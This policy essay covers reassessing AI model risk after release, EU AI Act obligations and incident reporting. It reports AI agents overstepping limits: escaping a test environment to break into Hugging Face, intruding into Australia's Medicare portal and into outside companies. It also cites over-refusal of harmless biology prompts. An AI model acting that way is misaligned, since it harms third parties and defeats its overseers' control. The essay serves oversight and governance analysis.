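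Evidence about who is asking is also weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, where a penetration tester can show a contract that names the computers to be attacked. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic found it difficult to determine intent in biological research, particularly when capable users hide their motives. Two of the five cases Anthropic disclosed involved gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to prepare for pandemics.

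Secrecy still has drawbacks in biology. Health services need to know which mutations to look for, and vaccine developers need data on how viruses evade immunity. Some biological results are also more like HAWK than influenza. If researchers discover that an AI-designed sequence gets past the software that screens DNA orders, they can warn the suppliers, wait for an update and then publish. A short delay can remove most of the danger in this case because the weakness is in a product that somebody maintains.

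For results that nobody can repair in this way, Sharma and colleagues suggest publishing the abstract openly and sharing the detailed methods only with authenticated researchers. This would preserve more of the benefit than rejecting the paper, but other scientists must still be able to find mistakes. A journal could have two independent laboratories check the restricted methods and publish their verdicts alongside the abstract. It could also set a date for reconsidering the restriction, since a dangerous method may become harmless once a vaccine exists.

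## Reassessment after release and who is responsible for it

Every decision about access is based on an assessment of one version of a model, with the safeguards, users and defences it had at the time. Any of these may change within a month. Somebody then has to notice the change, judge whether it matters, and restrict the model if it does.

### Why an assessment expires

An assessment can become outdated even if nobody alters the model. Suppose a developer decided in May that a hosted model added little to the danger of attacks on hospitals, because it could exploit a single flaw but lost track of what it had tried during a long break-in. In August, a programmer publishes free software that gives the model a running record of its attempts. The developer's reason for releasing the model no longer holds.

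Developers continue to train their models and adjust the safeguards after launch, and anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it without telling the developer. The group of users can also change. When OpenAI opened its life sciences model to organisations outside the United States, an assessment of the original American customers no longer covered everyone who could use it.

An estimate of a model's danger can become outdated as defences change. It may be too high after software makers repair the flaws the model can exploit, or too low when security companies are so busy that they turn victims away, as they did in autumn 2026. A reassessment should therefore be able to relax restrictions as well as tighten them.

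Small changes can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only when an update raises its score on a hazardous task by more than 5 points. Five updates that each add 3 points would not trigger a reassessment, even though together they raise the score by 15. The developer should compare each update with the last version it fully assessed, not just with the previous one.

### Running BioTIER again

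The best evidence of how quickly safeguards change comes from repeated runs of BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models refuse hazardous biology prompts and answer harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, using the same prompts and grading. SecureBio has since begun running the test regularly and reports the first results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

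| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
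| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Rose slightly, from an already high level |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Steady at about 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the three large shifts between May and July. Each model answered the same 398 hazardous prompts ten times, so random variation between two runs should seldom exceed about 2 points. Also, Gemini's refusals all came from the model itself in May, while nearly all of those in July were blocks by a separate filter. SecureBio traced the changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 to such filters too.

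For Claude Opus 5.5, the rise from 37.3% to 56.7% is equivalent to answering about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts, while its refusal of hazardous ones barely changed. This result fits Anthropic's statement on 9 November that it had continued to reduce its filters' false alarms. The change was good for biologists, but the model still declined more than two-fifths of the questions that everyone should be able to ask.

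Grok 4.7's change is more worrying, although it looks smaller. Its refusal rate fell by about 8.5 points, so the share of hazardous prompts it answered rose by nearly three-quarters, from 11.5% to about 20%.

A test at launch measures a model's safeguards only as they are that day. A laboratory choosing a model, or a regulator comparing several, would have had the wrong figure for either model within weeks if it relied on that result. Most of the other models SecureBio follows have been steady so far, but only repeated testing could show which ones.

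Repeated BioTIER runs wouldn't detect that a model had become better at biology, because the test covers only willingness. They also can't show whether somebody could now assemble a hazardous answer from several harmless-looking prompts, and they don't cover the more permissive versions that companies offer to verified customers.

### Triggers, an owner and the power to restrict

A developer can decide before release which changes will reopen the assessment, who will deal with them and how soon. The deadlines below are suggestions for a hosted model:

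| Trigger | Example | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | Free software helps the model manage long break-ins | Repeat the hazardous tasks with the new tool | Two weeks |
| Further training | An update improves the model's coding | Compare it with the last fully assessed version | Before the update goes live |
| Altered safeguards | The developer loosens a filter | Test refusals of hazardous and harmless requests | Before the change and a week after it |
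| New users | Access opens to another country or profession | Review the vetting and the threat scenarios | Before access opens |
| Changed defences | Attackers get past the screening of DNA orders | Estimate the affected step again | Two weeks, or a day if a defence has failed |
| Serious warning | An outside tester reports a hidden fault | Restrict the model if the harm could be severe, then investigate | One day |
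| Passage of time | Nothing else has prompted a review | Check whether the old assumptions still hold | Six months |

One named person should be responsible for the procedure, with a deputy for holidays. That person needs the power to restrict the model immediately, without the consent of the team that sells it. The company's leadership could lift the restriction, but only in writing and with reasons. If the deadline passes without a decision, the restriction should take effect automatically. Otherwise, a busy company can keep a dangerous model available by postponing the decision.

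Frequent testing will produce false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a model every week and reacts to any change that chance alone would produce one time in twenty. It would have about 2.6 false alarms a year. If it repeats the test and reacts only when both runs show the change, it would have about 0.13 a year, or one every eight years or so, provided the two runs are independent. If the possible harm is severe, the owner can restrict the model while waiting for the second run.

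A restriction can be narrow, such as blocking one subject, disconnecting one tool or suspending one group of customers. These restrictions don't work on a model people have downloaded. Its owner can only stop distributing it, warn the people who maintain the defences, and apply the reassessment's findings to the next release.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen models escaping in late May but let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on. The owner should therefore also have the power to stop a test.

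### What the EU requires of providers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most powerful ones. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

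The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. It asks providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Providers are also asked to run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, based for example on time, computing power used in training, user access or the tools available to the model. After release, they should monitor the model and take account of serious incidents.

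In a full assessment, the provider identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider must do a full assessment at least before release and again when certain conditions arise later, but it need not repeat parts that are still valid. It must also describe who in the company is responsible for the risks.

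This reassessment procedure is close to sound, and its best feature is the duty to choose triggers in advance. Its weakness is that each provider writes its own triggers and criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge them, but it needs enough staff to do so. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026.

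Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the formal power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Incident reports have a narrower purpose than reassessment, because a provider usually files one only after harm. Under the code, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The first report can be incomplete, which is sensible because the cause is seldom clear by then. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the American rules. California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New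 York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, with essentially the same definition of an incident. So far, no escape by an AI system has clearly met that definition.

### GovAI's criticisms of biological risk reporting

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, makes three criticisms of the current arrangements. Regulators can't easily compare providers' evaluations, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Evaluations concentrate on the ordinary public version of a model and cover others, such as trusted-access versions, less consistently. Regulators also see little of how providers monitor biological risks, pass warnings up the company and respond to them.

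The first criticism matters because companies define "uplift" differently, so two reports of "no significant uplift" may not be comparable. GovAI wants a standard format for reporting it. A regulator would still need the trial's size and confidence interval, because a standard format can make a weak study look more reliable than it is.

GovAI's other priorities are to evaluate trusted-access versions, report how well safeguards withstand misuse, set up monitoring and incident reporting after release, and link each capability threshold to a named response. Linking thresholds to responses would probably help reassessment most, because a provider that has already promised a response can't negotiate it after seeing the results. Several of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

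GovAI has a professional interest in more evaluation. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had hired a consortium including SecureBio and GovAI to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. GovAI's criticisms are still easy to confirm from the companies' published reports.

### Following one finding

SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra seldom refused hazardous tasks when run without its filters. OpenAI supplied a corrected version a week after the preliminary report. The finding led to a fix because SecureBio could report directly to people who were able to repair the model and had a release date to meet.

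The next recipient would be a regulator, but OpenAI was not clearly required to report the fault because nobody had come to harm. A provider can describe such a fault in its regular safety report to the AI Office, but may treat it as already solved. SecureBio's contract with the AI Office doesn't ensure that the office learns of such faults, because a tester usually needs the developer's permission to share confidential results.

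An ethics committee is even less likely to hear about the fault. Suppose a university group uses a version of the model without filters, and its committee approved the project on the assumption that the model itself would refuse the most dangerous requests. The fault makes that assumption false. The developer knows its customer but has probably never heard of the committee. The committee could solve this by requiring the researchers, as a condition of approval, to forward to it any safety notice they receive.

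Other researchers need the finding to check other models for the same fault. SecureBio published the overall result but not the hazardous task. This was the right compromise, although another laboratory has to build its own task and may not reproduce the conditions that exposed the fault.

Differences in scoring could hide a problem that an earlier tester found. SecureBio was still concerned when GPT-6.2 Astra helped with a harmless substitute for a hazardous request. Under the BioTIER rules that Marshall and colleagues describe, however, an answer counts as a refusal if it gives adjacent information instead of what the user wanted. A second tester using those rules might report a much higher refusal rate and conclude that the model was safe. Testers should therefore report each finding with the model version, the safeguards in place, the date, the number of attempts and the rule for counting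 a refusal.

The last obstacle is a lack of authority. SecureBio could not have delayed the release, and most German ethics committees can only advise. Even a recipient with authority may get the message late. Fischer and Presta recount how an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare health system. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

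GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. It recommends both for serious cases. It also recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Near-miss reporting is the most useful addition, because a report of the escapes OpenAI saw in May might have prompted an outside investigation before July.

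### Does the research exemption cover testing before release?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers are still using for research or prototyping. Read literally, these provisions exclude an internal test of an unreleased model from the Act, even if the model breaks into another company's systems during the test.

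In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports the Commission's contrary view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The code of practice also covers development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

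The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The AI Act is product legislation designed around the moment a product goes on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that does damage before then. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) treats scientific research and product-oriented research as separate exceptions. The exception for product-oriented research is the relevant one here, because OpenAI and Anthropic develop models mainly to sell access to them.

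The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't resolve the question either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant its evaluation to stay in a closed environment, so the incident was an accident during a simulated test, although it had real victims.

The Commission's reading is more persuasive for a model that a company later sells, because the duty to assess it before release would mean little if nobody could examine how the company had tested it. The reading is weakest for a model the company never intends to release. Such models may be the most capable, so legislators should cover them explicitly, as GovAI's brief recommends for incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

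Researchers also disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Fischer and Presta consider it arguably outside the legal definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, infrastructure failure or similar harm. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office about it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May, which involved the software platform RubyGems.

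The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. Anthropic had also disclosed that a model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

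Even a successful case might do little to prevent the next accident. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model concerned and now uses another. An order to change how the provider isolates its tests would be more useful than an order to withdraw one model.

### Who has to act?

The law doesn't settle who is responsible in many cases, and philosophers and ethicists have proposed several ways to decide. A hypothetical case can test these proposals. In March, an outside tester warns a developer that the version of its model for verified security firms will write programs that break into a common hospital system. The developer schedules a repair for June. In May, criminals steal a security firm's login, use it to obtain such a program, and lock a hospital's computers. The hospital had put off installing a fix that its software supplier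 released in April.

The criminals are most to blame, but the developer, the security firm and the hospital could each have made the attack harder. The philosopher Seumas Miller understands collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which each individual shares with the others for an outcome that none of them controls alone. On this view, the developer can't excuse itself by saying that security is the industry's task, because that task consists of what the industry's members do.

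When responsibility is shared, an institution still has to define each member's part. The developer may sincerely believe that its part is to make a repair in June. But suspending the permissive version in March would have stopped the criminals from getting the program from this model, whatever the hospital did. The developer would therefore be wrong to argue in this case that its own efforts were pointless while hospitals left flaws unfixed.

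Grinbaum and Adomaitis would share responsibility among the people who design a model, choose its training data, add its controls, build products on it and use it. They think researchers should not be liable for everything their system might ever do, just as parents don't answer indefinitely for their children. Unlimited liability, they argue, would lead to the "infantilization of technology".

This limit is fair up to March, because the developer could not have foreseen every hospital program its model might attack, and nobody should blame it just for building a capable model. After the warning, it knew about a particular danger and could remove it in an afternoon. The comparison with parents also suits a downloaded model better than a hosted one, since a company keeps complete control over the copy on its servers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis call for criteria to divide responsibility but don't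 supply them, so their proposal doesn't settle who should have suspended access.

Bryn Williams-Jones, the bioethicist who wrote the Impact Ethics essay, comes closer by asking who is in a position to notice a risk and what they are able or willing to do about it. In the invented case, the tester noticed the risk and the developer could act on it. After the theft, the security firm was best placed to notice the stolen login, and the hospital could have installed the fix at any time from April. This question is useful for finding gaps, but someone who is able to act isn't necessarily obliged to.

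An additional rule would require anyone who learns of a serious danger to tell someone who can stop it, and to keep trying until such a person accepts the task. Anyone who can stop the danger without undue burden would have to do so or record why not, and this duty would last until someone else took over. Under this rule, the developer would have had to suspend the version in March, the security firm would have had to report the stolen login as soon as it knew, and the hospital would have had to install the fix or protect the system in another way. If the developer ignored the warning, the tester would have had to approach the regulator.

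Several people can each owe the whole duty to prevent a harm. If five people see a child drowning, each has to help until the child is safe. A court can later divide compensation according to how much each party contributed to the harm. But when people treat the duty to prevent harm as divisible too, shared responsibility leaves nobody obliged to act.

Some duties remain even for people who took proper care. Suppose the developer had suspended the version on the day of the warning, but the criminals had obtained the program the evening before. The developer would deserve little blame, but it would still have to warn hospitals, preserve its records for investigators and tell other developers what to look for, because it would have information that nobody else had.

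It can be hard to establish whether someone took proper care. Gori raises a similar problem with the EU's product liability rules, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. For AI, the question is whether it is enough that the company didn't want the harm, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan observe that no procedure clearly separates misuse from unintended use, which makes good intentions even harder to judge. Conduct is the better test, and a dated record of each warning, decision and restriction would let an investigator apply it.
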